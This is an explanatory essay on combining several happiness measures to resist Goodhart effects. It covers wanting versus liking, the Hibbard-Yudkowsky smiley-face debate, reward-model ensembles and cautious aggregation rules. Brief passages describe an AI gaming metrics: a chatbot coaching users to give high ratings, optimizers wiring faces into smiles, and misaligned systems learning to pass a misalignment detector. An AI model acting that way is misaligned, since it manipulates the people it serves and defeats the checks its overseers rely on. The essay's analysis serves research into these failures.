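# Combining Several Measures of Happiness to Resist Goodhart Effects

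## What it means to combine measures of happiness, and why anyone would

A happiness proxy, or measure, is something observable that stands in for how happy a person is, such as a questionnaire rating, a smile, a heart rate or a pattern of brain activity. Psychologists, governments and technology companies use proxies because nobody can observe another person's happiness directly. The happiness itself is the target, which the proxies should track. Combining measures means judging a moment, an action or a policy by several proxies together. Someone might average them, go by the lowest, or act only when they agree.

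Combining measures is most appealing when an AI system has the job of making people happier. Such a system is an optimizer, meaning any process, human or machine, that searches for actions that score high on a measure. An optimizer can easily raise a single proxy without making anyone happier, for example by talking people into a higher rating, asking them to smile, or slowing their pulse with a beta blocker. But if no single trick works on every proxy, the easiest way to raise all of them may be to make people happier. Industry guidelines now also call for several measures. How well this approach works depends on what the measures record, how they fail, and what "happiness" means.

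### Four families of measure

Self-report is whatever people tell others about their own feelings, from a mood rating between one and ten to an answer about life as a whole. It is the natural place to start because happiness is at least partly a matter of how things feel to the person, but it can miss things. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Kent Berridge (2018) disputes the view that verbal report is the gold standard for emotion. In one experiment he cites, thirsty volunteers poured and drank more of a fruit drink, and would pay more for it, after seeing happy faces too briefly to notice them than after seeing neutral faces, but their mood ratings did not change.

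Measures of behavior and expression cover what people do (which song they replay, how long they stay, what they pay for) and what their faces, voices and posture reveal while they do it. Choices show what someone pursues, while expressions show how they react to something that has already happened.

Physiological measures such as heart rate, sweating, muscle tension and hormone levels show how aroused or strained the body is. Most people can't fake them on request, but heart rate rises in terror as well as in delight.

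Brain signals come from scanners or electrodes and record activity in regions that respond to reward. These signals do not all track the same thing, even though they can seem like the most direct measure of happiness. In the imaging study *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals*, the nucleus accumbens, deep in the forebrain, responded differently to food cues that participants went on to accept and cues they went on to decline. It showed no significant response to whether juice then arrived. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, did respond to the juice. The researchers interpret the first response as anticipation and the second as enjoyment, but they took no pleasure ratings and rely on earlier work to link the second response to enjoyment.

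### Wanting and liking

For more than three decades, Berridge, a neuroscientist at the University of Michigan, has studied the difference between anticipating a reward and enjoying it. He calls the pleasure a reward gives "liking" and the motivation to get it "wanting." Until the late 1980s he assumed, like most of his field, that these were the same thing and that the brain chemical dopamine produced it.

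His laboratory measures liking in animals by their facial reactions. In *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (Murata and Berridge, 2026), sugar water runs through a thin tube into a rat's mouth for a minute while a camera films from below, and the researchers then score the video frame by frame. They count tongue protrusions and paw licks as liking, and gapes and head shakes as disgust. Human infants make many of the same faces. Because the sugar water arrives through a tube, the rat does not have to seek or choose anything. How much an animal eats when left to itself depends on its motivation as well as its pleasure, as the review *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* points out, so intake and facial reactions can diverge.

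Berridge's group separated wanting from liking by destroying the dopamine system in rats. Terry Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the neighboring dorsal striatum. These rats never ate, drank or pursued any other reward of their own accord. Yet their liking reactions to sugar in the mouth stayed normal, and they could still learn to find a sweet taste disgusting. When the researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system with an electrode, Berridge reports, rats ate intensely but showed no extra liking.

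*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Mike Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment in which rats learned that when a metal lever appeared, brine with about as much sodium chloride as the Dead Sea would be squirted into their mouths. After at least fifty pairings, the rats turned away from the lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The experimenters then gave them injections that mimic salt deficiency, a state the rats had never been in. The next day, the lever appeared but no brine followed. The rats went straight to the lever, sniffed it, gnawed it, and pressed it more than ten times as often as on any earlier day, although they had only ever found the brine disgusting. Over 80% of them also made some facial expressions of liking toward the end of the lever's appearances, so the experiment shows wanting without any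 past pleasure to explain it, but not wanting without any liking.

Something similar happens in people. Parkinson's patients, who are short of dopamine, can be apathetic about rewards and still give normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes. An experiment by Fischman, which Terry Robinson and Berridge retell, is more relevant to combining measures. Cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They felt no pleasure or arousal from the dose, showed no detectable change in heart or circulation, and insisted that both buttons delivered placebo, but they still pressed the cocaine button more. More careful measurement would not have made self-report, physiology, and behavior agree, because the button presses were already an accurate record of wanting.

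Not everyone accepts such a sharp division between wanting and liking. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* lays out the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls's theory that genes specify a reward once, and that this one specification produces both the effort to get the reward and the emotion on getting it. Wanting and liking would then normally go together. The clearest separations do come from toxins, electrodes and drugs. In ordinary conditions, a measure of wanting may work well as a measure of liking, but it may fail under an optimizer, which isn't limited to those conditions.

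Some evidence also comes from research that did not use drugs or surgery. Schulz, Klaus and colleagues (2026), in *Blunted anticipation, but not consummation, of food rewards in depression*, had 52 patients with depression and 51 healthy volunteers rate snacks, first from pictures and then while seeing and tasting the food itself. The groups liked the snacks about equally at both stages. Patients wanted them less, by about five points on a hundred-point scale, but only while the food was still distant. The evidence for that difference is weak, and the team classed it as "anecdotal" in its own Bayesian analysis. A second finding has firmer support. The Snaith-Hamilton Pleasure Scale, a questionnaire that many researchers use to measure people's capacity for pleasure, was largely picking up something else in this study. Worse scores on it went with lower wanting before the food arrived but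 had no reliable link with liking.

All this makes it doubtful that happiness has a single best measure. Choices tend to reflect wanting, facial reactions tend to reflect liking, and questionnaires pick up a mixture of both that depends on the wording. That is a reason to use several measures, though they may not all be measuring the same thing.

### Hibbard's proposal and Yudkowsky's smiley faces

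The AI discussion began with a proposal to combine measures. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Bill Hibbard (2001), a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed giving future machines an innate love of human beings instead of rules, because he expected a clever machine to look for loopholes in rules. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into much more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them. He suggested adding predictions of future happiness, and quality-of-life measures such as health and wealth. He also warned against reducing the machines' values to one number such as average happiness, since a machine could raise the average by letting unhappy people die. He wanted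 machines to act instead like a mother who puts her energy into whichever child needs it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to treat the safety of advanced AI as a technical problem, responded to the proposal in a 2006 draft chapter by asking whether a superintelligence with such values would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. In *Re: Two draft papers*, an email to several discussion lists, Hibbard (2006) answered that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognizes human expressions better than any human does, and that it "will certainly not be fooled" by such pictures. He complained there and in *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) that Yudkowsky had attributed the defects of one kind of neural network to his proposal. He also pointed to a design he had published in 2004, in which the system keeps learning to recognize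 happiness, corrected by agreement from the people it currently recognizes as human, while a separate process learns how to act.

Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories*, which makes two arguments that are easy to confuse. The first concerns learning from examples. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and the number of ways to sort them into "smile" and "not smile" is 2 raised to that number. Any realistic set of training photographs fits a vast number of these sortings. Suppose the photographs show smiles on one side and frowns, cats and boats on the other. One rule that fits them classifies a molecular smiley face as a smile, and another that fits equally well does not. The right answer seems obvious to people because they judge by what they want, which is not in the photographs. Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a story,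 which he says may not be true, about a US Army neural network that seemed to detect camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

The other argument assumes that the machine's concept of a smile matches Hibbard's in every case. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it appears to work. Once it is strong enough, it can wire faces into permanent smiles and copy them, and each one still counts as a smile. Yudkowsky remarks that the 2004 design would only shift the machine's efforts to producing things that resemble programmers who agree.

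Later evidence has favored Hibbard on whether machines can recognize happiness. The online essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* observes that GPT-4 seemed to follow human directions and act within moral constraints pretty well, and considers whether Yudkowsky and his colleagues should conclude that alignment is easier than they thought. Current models can explain why a microscopic smiley face is not a happy person. The strongest version of Hibbard's position is that the capability that makes a machine dangerous also lets it make such distinctions, and that people who are still around to agree or object can decide the cases nobody foresaw.

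But Yudkowsky has the better case here, because the wired faces never depended on poor recognition. Adding voice and posture does not obviously help, since they come from the same body as the face, and whatever can fix the face in position can probably fix them too. Choosing a better-sounding goal is not enough either. *Happiness maximizer*, a short wiki entry by Yudkowsky and other contributors, describes a familiar progression from smiley faces to pleasure, then to happiness, then to "true happiness", and finally to telling the machine to do what one means. The word "just", as in "just maximize pleasure", becomes less fitting at each step. The exchange left open whether it would help to combine measures that differ more than a face and a voice do. A machine would then have to force a smile, a diary entry, a stress hormone and a pattern of brain activity all at once, and whether a single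 action could do that, with brain stimulation the obvious candidate, is a question of fact.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Yudkowsky's worry is an extreme case of a pattern that the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) opens with a case from 1902, when French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for every rat's tail. Residents delivered thousands of tails, but tailless rats soon appeared in the streets, and some people began to breed rats for the bounty.

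*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In the paper's model, each state of the world *s* has a true value G(*s*) and a measured value M(*s*). A decision-maker can see only M(*s*), and accepts only states where it reaches some threshold. The relationship between M and G can then fail in four ways.

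Regressional Goodhart needs nothing more than noise. If M = G + X, where X is random error, then picking the highest M also picks out a high X. Suppose a holiday company looks through a thousand customer ratings for the best trip it ever ran. The winner was probably a good trip, and the customer was probably also in a generous mood that day. When G and X are independent and normally distributed, and X averages zero, the expected happiness behind a rating *m* is

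μ + (*m* − μ) · σ²_G / (σ²_G + σ²_X)

where μ is the average and the σ² terms are the variances of happiness and of error. If the two variances are equal, a trip that customers rated four points above average was, on average, two points better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant, since every inexact measure suffers from it. It is also fairly harmless. In this simple model the top-rated trip is still the best bet, only less good than it looks.

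Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimization creates conditions in which the old relationship between a measure and its target no longer holds. For example, researchers might calibrate a happiness score on several thousand ordinary days, when smiles, ratings and heart rate all agree. A drug then produces a euphoria that occurs nowhere in the calibration data. The score rises above the calibrated range, and the researchers can't tell what it means. They may have fitted a straight line to a relationship that curves at higher values. The mechanism itself may also change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built to measure.

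A forced smile is an example of causal Goodhart. Happiness causes smiles, so the two are correlated, but producing a smile some other way doesn't produce happiness. The simplest form is metric manipulation, as when a teacher changes pupils' grades without teaching them anything. Another form in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme bears directly on combining measures. Two school tests correlate because both depend partly on what pupils know and partly on general test-taking skill. A teacher who drills that skill raises both scores, so adding the second test as a check on the first doesn't reveal the problem.

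Adversarial Goodhart involves another agent with its own aims. A care home whose funding depends on its residents' satisfaction may coach them in what to tell the inspector, so that their answers track the home's financial interest. John and colleagues argue that gaming requires no intention to cheat, because selecting on an imperfect proxy creates the pressure by itself. A chatbot trained on user ratings could come to coach its users simply because the versions that coached scored higher.

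Manheim and Garrabrant analyze a single metric and remark that several metrics follow "similar dynamics". That seems too pessimistic for regressional error, because there is little reason to expect the random error in a customer's rating to match the random error in the same customer's heart rate. They may well be right about the causal, extremal and adversarial variants, depending on whether one action can affect all the measures.

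### Readings of one thing, or parts of a whole

People combine measures for two reasons and seldom specify which. One is to cancel out errors, as when a navigator takes three readings of the same star. The other is to cover the separate parts of something, as when a doctor checks blood pressure, eyesight and lungs because a patient can have trouble in one alone. People combine happiness measures for both reasons. A smile, a mood rating and a calm pulse might be three imperfect readings of how pleasant an afternoon was. Pleasure, friendship and a sense of purpose are more plausibly parts of a good life.

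In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth makes a closely related distinction. A subset proxy covers some of the things that matter and omits the rest, whereas a correlated proxy measures something that does not matter in itself but tends to accompany what does. To show how badly optimizing a subset proxy can turn out, Neth gives an example in which only happiness, *x*, and beauty, *y*, have value. The value of a world is *x* + *y*, neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2^*x* + 2^*y* be at most 20. The best possible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that measures happiness alone pushes *x* to about 4.25 and beauty to zero, for a total of 4.25. That is a clear loss if the world started with 3 of each, but a small gain if it started with 2 of each, and Neth notes that neglecting a part does not always leave things worse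 than before. In the model he takes from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, where everything good competes for the same resources, full optimization drives every feature that the proxy omits down to its lowest possible level.

The choice of formula depends on whether the measures are readings of one quantity or distinct parts of happiness. Suppose three measures of someone's week come out at 9, 9 and 2. If they are readings of one quantity, the 2 is probably an error, and it makes sense to use an average that gives less weight to less reliable instruments, or a median, which ignores the outlier. If they are parts, the 2 is a fact about the person's life. An average would let plenty of pleasure make up for having no friends, and someone who rejects that trade needs a formula that gives extra weight to the weakest part or uses only that part. The reason to add a fourth measure also differs: a new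 reading is useful if its errors differ from those of the existing readings, while a missing part should be added even if it correlates with none of the others.

This is less clear when an optimizer is pushing the scores up. The 2 may then be the only score it has not yet corrupted, so the low score deserves attention even if all three measures track the same thing.

Hibbard's list mixed readings of a feeling (faces, voices and body language) with parts of a good life, or perhaps causes of one (health and wealth). A plain average over all five would treat poverty as a noisy reading of a feeling. Wanting is harder to classify. How often people come back to an app is a poor measure of how much they enjoy it, and averaging won't remove the error, because a system that learns to make people want the app more will widen the gap between wanting and enjoyment as it improves. Someone who thinks that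 being drawn to things belongs to a good life could still count wanting as a part of it, with its own weight. But Fischman's cocaine users pressed a button they believed was worthless, which is a reason to keep that weight small.

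## Theory: what averaging several measures removes and what it leaves

A small model is enough to work out what averaging does. Suppose *J* measures of the same week each equal the person's happiness plus an error with mean zero and variance *s*². Let *r* be the average correlation between the errors of any two measures. If *r* is zero, knowing that someone's mood rating is too high doesn't help predict the error in their heart rate measure. If *r* is one, every measure is wrong by the same amount in the same direction.

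### How much error an average removes

Each measure contains the person's happiness exactly once, so the average does too, and only the errors need working out. The variance of a sum of errors is the sum of their variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. That makes *J* variances of *s*² and *J*(*J* − 1) covariances, which average *rs*². Dividing the sum by *J* divides its variance by *J*², so the variance of the average error is

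*s*²(1/*J* + *r*(*J* − 1)/*J*)

With four measures and *s* = 1, the average has an error variance of 0.25 if the errors are independent and 0.625 if *r* is 0.5.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express the same loss as an effective number of measures,

*J* / (1 + (*J* − 1)*r*)

which is how many measures with independent errors would give an equally accurate average. Four measures with *r* = 0.5 are worth 1.6. A hundred are worth 1.98, and no number of them is worth more than 2, because the variance only ever falls to *rs*². The basic result is an old one. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller set of independent ones, and worked out upper limits on how precise such a set can be.

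Such a floor arises most simply when each measure's error has a shared part, *c*, which is identical in all the measures, and an independent part, *u*, which is specific to that measure. The average of *J* measures then has an error variance of Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*, so adding measures reduces only the second term. For example, someone who wants to please a researcher may give a high rating, smile and speak brightly. A fourth measure, such as posture, would probably just pick up the same politeness.

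Changing the weights doesn't remove *c*, because any weights that add up to one leave all of *c* in the average. Weights do matter when some measures are noisier than others. If one measure has an error variance of 1 and another has 4, and the errors are independent, their plain average has an error variance of 1.25, which is worse than using the better measure alone. Giving the better measure a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2 lowers the variance to 0.8.

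Averaging works even better when errors run in opposite directions than when they are independent. For example, some people tend to agree with statements on a questionnaire regardless of content. This raises their happiness score on "I feel cheerful" and lowers it on "I feel gloomy", which researchers score in reverse, so the two errors cancel in the average.

It is hard to guess *r* from how different the measures look. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a lower correlation, 0.21, and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Varying the model family or prompt style did not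 eliminate their shared errors. A rating and a heart rate differ more than two language models do, so *r* may well be lower for measures of happiness, but it still has to be measured.

### What a search does to the remaining error

An optimizer that picks the option with the highest average score also selects for the error left in that average. This is regressional Goodhart again, with the error variance of the average, *v*, replacing that of a single measure. If happiness has variance 1 and everything is normally distributed, each extra point of averaged score predicts 1/(1 + *v*) extra points of happiness. One measure with *s* = 1 gives 0.5, four measures with independent errors give 0.8, and four whose errors correlate at *r* = 0.5 give about 0.62.

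The error may also depend on happiness itself, for example when people exaggerate their good moods. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) analyze this case in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. If happiness has variance *a*, the error has variance *b*, and their covariance is *c*, each point of a very high score is worth (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*) points of happiness. With a covariance of 0.3, the figure of 0.62 drops to 0.58. Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that as the bar for selection rises, the correlation between score and target among the options that clear it falls to zero, but the expected value of the target keeps rising. They call this benign Goodhart. The few best-scoring holidays would then all be very good, but their scores would be nearly useless for ranking them.

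Afrin and Shihab add search pressure. Suppose an optimizer scores *K* options and takes the one with the highest average. Their key assumption is that extreme errors are no more common than in a normal distribution with variance *v*. It follows that, for any positive number λ, the expected value of the largest error among the *K* options is at most log *K*/λ + λ*v*/2. The first term shrinks as λ grows and the second term grows. At the best compromise, the total is

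√(2*v* log *K*)

where the logarithm is natural. The winner's score can't overstate its true value by more than this on average. For a thousand options the limit is about 1.9 for the four independent measures and 2.9 for the four correlated ones. Going from a thousand options to a million raises both limits by only 41%.

The overstatement is usually much smaller than the limit. In the normal model with a target variance of 1, the score of the winner among a thousand options is too high by about 0.7 with independent errors and 1.6 with correlated ones. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations of 120 combinations of panel size, correlation and number of options, the overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit.

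How much the person gains from the search matters more than the overstatement. The option that scores highest out of a thousand on a single measure is, on average, 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical option. Averaging four correlated measures raises that to 2.5, averaging four independent ones raises it to 2.9, and a perfect measure would reach 3.2. So in this model, even measures with a lot of shared error are worth averaging, and searching harder never does harm.

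The limit still holds when an optimizer uses earlier scores to decide which options to try next, as long as the errors remain just as well behaved given everything the optimizer has already seen. An optimizer that learns where the measures err and then searches there violates this condition.

### Large panels and shared bias

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens as more measures are averaged when the measures are reward models, the learned programs that score an AI system's outputs during training. In its theorem, developers draw reward models independently from some distribution (repeated training runs, for instance), average their scores, and train a language model on the average, with a penalty for moving far from its original behavior. As the number of reward models grows, the true quality of the result approaches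 what the developers would have got by training on the mean of the whole distribution. That mean is the correct reward if the individual errors cancel. But if every reward model overrates flattery, the mean does too, and averaging more of them does not correct the error.

The remaining distance shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, so halving it takes four times as many reward models. The multiplier on 1/√*n* depends heavily on λ. If scores lie between −1 and 1, its worst-case value is about 7 when λ is 1 and nearly five billion when λ is 0.1. These are upper bounds, and the real values may be far lower. Still, a panel large enough for gentle optimization may be much too small for strong optimization. The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of measures, which happiness researchers don't have.

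### Heavy-tailed error

The reassuring numbers above all come from models in which extreme errors are very rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines heavy-tailed errors, for which the chance of a value above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential as *x* grows. Share returns are a familiar example of a heavy-tailed quantity. Suppose happiness varies normally and a measure of it has a heavy-tailed error. A moderately high score probably belongs to a fairly good day, but an extremely high score almost certainly belongs to an ordinary day with an enormous error, because an error that large is much more likely than a day that good.

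Kwa and colleagues proved that when the error is independent of the target and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected value of the target falls back to its overall average as the required score rises, so the optimization achieves nothing. If the error is independent and light-tailed, such as a normally distributed one, and the target has no upper limit, the expected value of the target instead rises without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also found that the tail of the error determines the outcome, and they distinguish merely useless over-optimization from the harmful kind.

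Heavy tails also undermine the penalty that keeps a trained model close to its original behavior. The model can raise its average score by taking an action with an extremely high score *t* on about one occasion in *t*. It behaves normally the rest of the time, so the penalty is close to zero. Picking the best of *n* samples is safer. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that this method avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of rewards, including some heavy-tailed ones, because the score can grow only as a power of log *n*.

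Averaging makes huge errors rarer but leaves the tail heavy. Suppose the chance of an error above *x* falls as 1/*x*³. When the average of four independent errors exceeds some large *t*, it is nearly always because one of them exceeds 4*t* by itself, which is 64 times less likely than exceeding *t*. Any of the four errors could be that large, so the average exceeds *t* about a sixteenth as often as a single error does. But the chance still falls as 1/*t*³, and a long enough search will find cases where the average error is very large.

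*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a target that has a maximum, as happiness presumably does. With normal errors, a longer search always helps. The benefit levels off with errors from the Laplace distribution, whose tails are somewhat heavier, and eventually disappears with power-law tails. In simulations with up to 512 options and the heaviest-tailed errors, the true value of the top-scoring option rose and then fell as the number of options grew, at all six correlations tested between score and target. A higher correlation delayed the fall and made it milder. An average of several measures correlates better with happiness than one measure does, so it should also delay the fall.

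A happiness rating from one to ten can't be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, and neither can heart rate, which also has limits. Kwa and colleagues point out that bounding a score prevents the catastrophe but ignores real differences beyond the bound. The two reward models they tested also seemed to have light tails. But light tails alone don't make it safe to select hard on a measure. A measure could be unbiased at every level of happiness, yet exact on very good and very bad days and noisy on average ones. Kwa and colleagues show that selecting hard on such a measure still leads back to average days, because only those days have any error to select.

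If the noise is greatest on bad days, things get worse. Gui and colleagues proved that even normally distributed errors can then make the winner of a long search worse than an option picked at random. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate how long this takes when there are only two kinds of option, good and bad. The average scores of the two kinds decide a short search, and the spreads decide a long one. The bad options catch up at around

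exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²))

options. Suppose good days score 7 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and bad days score 5 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The bad days catch up after about 3,000 options. Now replace the single measure with an average of four, and assume that the whole spread is measurement error. If the errors are independent, both spreads halve and the crossover moves to roughly 80 trillion options, which is as good as never for most purposes. If *r* is 0.5, it moves only to about 360,000, and with an unlimited number of such measures it would still come at about nine million. A company that tests different versions of an app won't get that far, but a computer running simulations might.

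### Outside the range of ordinary days

So far we have assumed that the relationship between happiness and the measures is the same at every score, which leaves out extremal Goodhart. In the simplest case, no available option combines a very high score with great happiness. Suppose happiness and an averaged score each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, but only combinations inside a circle of radius 5 are possible. At a score of 3, expected happiness is about 2.4, as the correlation would suggest. At a score of 4, happiness can't be above 3. At 4.8 it can't be above 1.4, and at the highest possible score, 5, it is zero. A search through a few thousand options would hardly ever come near the edge, but an exhaustive search would end there. Such limits seem likely wherever scoring well and being happy compete for the same time or attention. Adding measures raises the correlation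 within the circle, but there is no reason to expect it to move the edge.

Measures can also fail together because researchers calibrated them all on the same ordinary days. Suppose four measures all respond to bodily excitement, *x*, each with independent noise of variance 1, while happiness equals *x* − *x*²/20. On ordinary days *x* is spread evenly between 0 and 2, so the squared term never exceeds 0.2. Researchers testing the measures on such days would find an error correlation of about 0.004 and conclude that the four were nearly as good as four independent measures. At an excitement of 20, happiness is back to zero, but all four measures read about 20. Averaging them removes most of the noise but leaves the full 20-point error.

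More data from ordinary days would not help much. Gui and colleagues calculate that if a measure goes wrong only in the top fraction δ of its scores, a search can't reveal the fault until it covers about 1/δ options. For a fault in the top thousandth, picking the best of ten options can change the true result by at most 1% of the possible range, while picking the best of a thousand can change it by up to 63%. A company could therefore test a happiness score on small choices for years, find nothing wrong, and then give it to an optimizer whose choices nearly all fall in the faulty region.

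Knowing the exact correlations between pairs of measures is not enough to tell how often all of them fail at once. Suppose three measures each fail on half of all days, and any two fail together on a quarter of days, so every pairwise correlation is zero. All three might fail together on a quarter of days, or never.

### Holding one measure back

Researchers can also leave a second measure out of the average, optimize only the first, and use the second to check how well that worked. In the example of the holiday company's thousand ratings, the winning trip scored four points above average but was really only two points better. If the company also asked each customer's partner how the trip went, and the partners' errors were just as large but independent, the partner's expected rating of the winning trip would be two points above average, which is correct. The gap between the two scores would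 show that the first was too high.

If the customer's and partner's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the partner's answer will be three points above average and the gap will be one point instead of two. In general, if the correlation is *r*, the held-out measure reveals a fraction 1 − *r* of the overstatement. Holding it back gives a more accurate estimate of how good the chosen trip was, but it also gives the optimizer less information. If the company picked the best trip on the average of both measures, that trip would be 2.6 standard deviations better than typical, compared with 2.3 on the ratings alone.

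The check also becomes less reliable when the company uses it to choose a winner. If the company looks up the partner's answer only for a winner it has already chosen, it doesn't select on the partner's error, so *K* is 1 in Afrin and Shihab's formula and the limit on overstatement is zero. If it looks up the answers for ten finalists and keeps the one whose partner was most enthusiastic, it has begun to optimize the check, and the limit rises to 2.1.

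AI developers face the same choice when they have a test for whether a system does what they intend. The essay *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* works through a case in which 10% of the systems a developer might train are good, 90% of good systems pass the test and 90% of bad ones fail. A developer who trains systems without using the test, and keeps the first one that passes, has a 50% chance of getting a good one. If the developer instead trains systems to pass the test, and the test is easy to fool, the chance probably stays near 10%, because the bad systems learn to pass.

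A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that holding the test back from training is not always best. The odds that a system that passes is good equal the odds before the test multiplied by how much more often good systems pass than bad ones, and training affects both factors. If training against the test raised the share of good systems from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off even if the test became useless. This argument is fair, but it depends on training actually improving the systems, which a developer cannot easily check once the test has been used for training.

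The reply also makes the point, more important for happiness, that a test can lose its value before anyone trains on it if the training already includes something very similar. An AI system that learns to raise ratings and smiles has in effect practiced on every measure that depends on people seeming pleased. Keeping the partner's opinion out of the score would do little good if the system had learned to make customers gush about their holidays.

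Researchers might also use an outside measure to estimate how much error the others share, which Afrin and Shihab prove can't be determined from the scores alone. But the outside measure has its own noise. Subtracting it from each of the other measures adds the same noise to every difference, where it is indistinguishable from shared error. An outside measure with a noise variance of 0.5 would make the average of the four correlated measures appear to have an error variance of 1.125 instead of 0.625.

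One remedy is to use two outside measures whose errors are independent of each other and of everything else. Researchers estimate the errors once against each outside measure, then take the covariance between the two sets of estimates, which removes the noise from both. In simulation, this came within 0.002 of the true value of 0.625. For happiness, though, it requires two more measures that share no errors with the first four, and a shortage of such measures was the original problem.

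## Theory: taking the lowest measure and other cautious rules

An average lets a large gain on one measure make up for no gain on the others. If one action raises one measure by 2 and the other by 0, and a second action raises both by 1, the averages are equal, and an optimizer will take whichever action is easier. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a fixed weighted sum can therefore steer training toward the easier measures even when every measure is valid. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) proves a version of this for two measures. In one of its examples, 90% of the true reward depends on the harder measure. Training first raises the true reward and then lowers it toward 0.19, even though another available action is worth 0.83. The proof covers symmetric rules under which a high score on one measure alone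 beats a low score on both, which includes averaging but not taking the lowest measure.

### Three cautious rules

The minimum rule scores an action by the lowest of its standardized measures, each counted in standard deviations from its ordinary average. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) apply the rule to reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and give the main argument for it, which is that the minimum doesn't overrate an action as long as at least one measure doesn't. This can be a different measure for each action. If the condition holds and the minimum is 3, the action is worth at least 3, though a better action may have scored lower.

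Coste and colleagues also use an average with a disagreement penalty,

average − λ × (variance of the measures)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A threshold rule is another option. It rejects any action that fails to raise every measure by some set amount, and ranks the rest by their average.

The table applies these rules to three invented actions. The real improvement makes someone's week better and raises four measures by 1.5, 1, 1 and 0.5. The trick raises one measure by 5 and leaves the other three unchanged. The drug raises all four by 3 without making the person happier. The table uses λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.25.

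| Rule | Real improvement | Trick | Drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.00 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Average minus penalty | 0.94 | −1.09 | 3.00 |
| Threshold, then average | 1.00 | rejected | 3.00 |

The average ranks the trick above the real improvement, and the cautious rules all reverse that order. But every rule ranks the drug first. The drug even has an advantage over the real improvement because it affects every measure equally, while real improvements tend to affect some measures more than others.

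The variance penalty can lower the score when a single measure improves a lot. If only one of the four measures rises, the score increases until that measure is up by 1.33, then falls, and is below zero once the measure is up by more than 2.67. A patient whose mood rating rose by more than that while nothing else changed would score worse than a patient who had not improved at all. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) instead measures disagreement by the standard deviation, which grows only in proportion to the gap between that measure and the others. With λ at 0.5 in that version, artificially raising one of the four measures gives a score of exactly zero, however large the increase.

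### The price of gaming each rule

A rule's protection depends on how hard the measures are to fake. Suppose that raising a mood rating by one unit takes 1 unit of effort, a smile 4, a pulse reading 6 and a brain signal 9. The easiest way to raise the average by one unit is to raise the rating by four, which takes 4 units of effort. Raising the minimum by one unit means raising all four measures, which takes 20. The threshold rule requires about 8 units of effort and the variance penalty about 16.6.

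The effort needed to game each rule matters because the optimizer can also raise its score through real improvements. If a real improvement that raises every measure by one unit takes 10 units of effort, an optimizer will game the average but not the minimum. Adding a fifth measure that takes 10 units of effort to fake would add 10 units to the effort of gaming the minimum, but only 1 to the effort of gaming the average.

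A weighted average could do as well as the minimum here. With weights of 0.05, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.45, in proportion to the costs, faking a one-unit rise in the average costs 20 whichever measures are faked. But the designers would have to know what each measure costs to fake, which the minimum rule doesn't require.

The measures may also have a common cause, a single action that raises all four by one unit for 3 units of effort, which is less than faking the rating alone takes. This action raises both the average and the minimum by one, so it defeats both rules with the same effort, and the choice between them makes no difference once an optimizer has found it.

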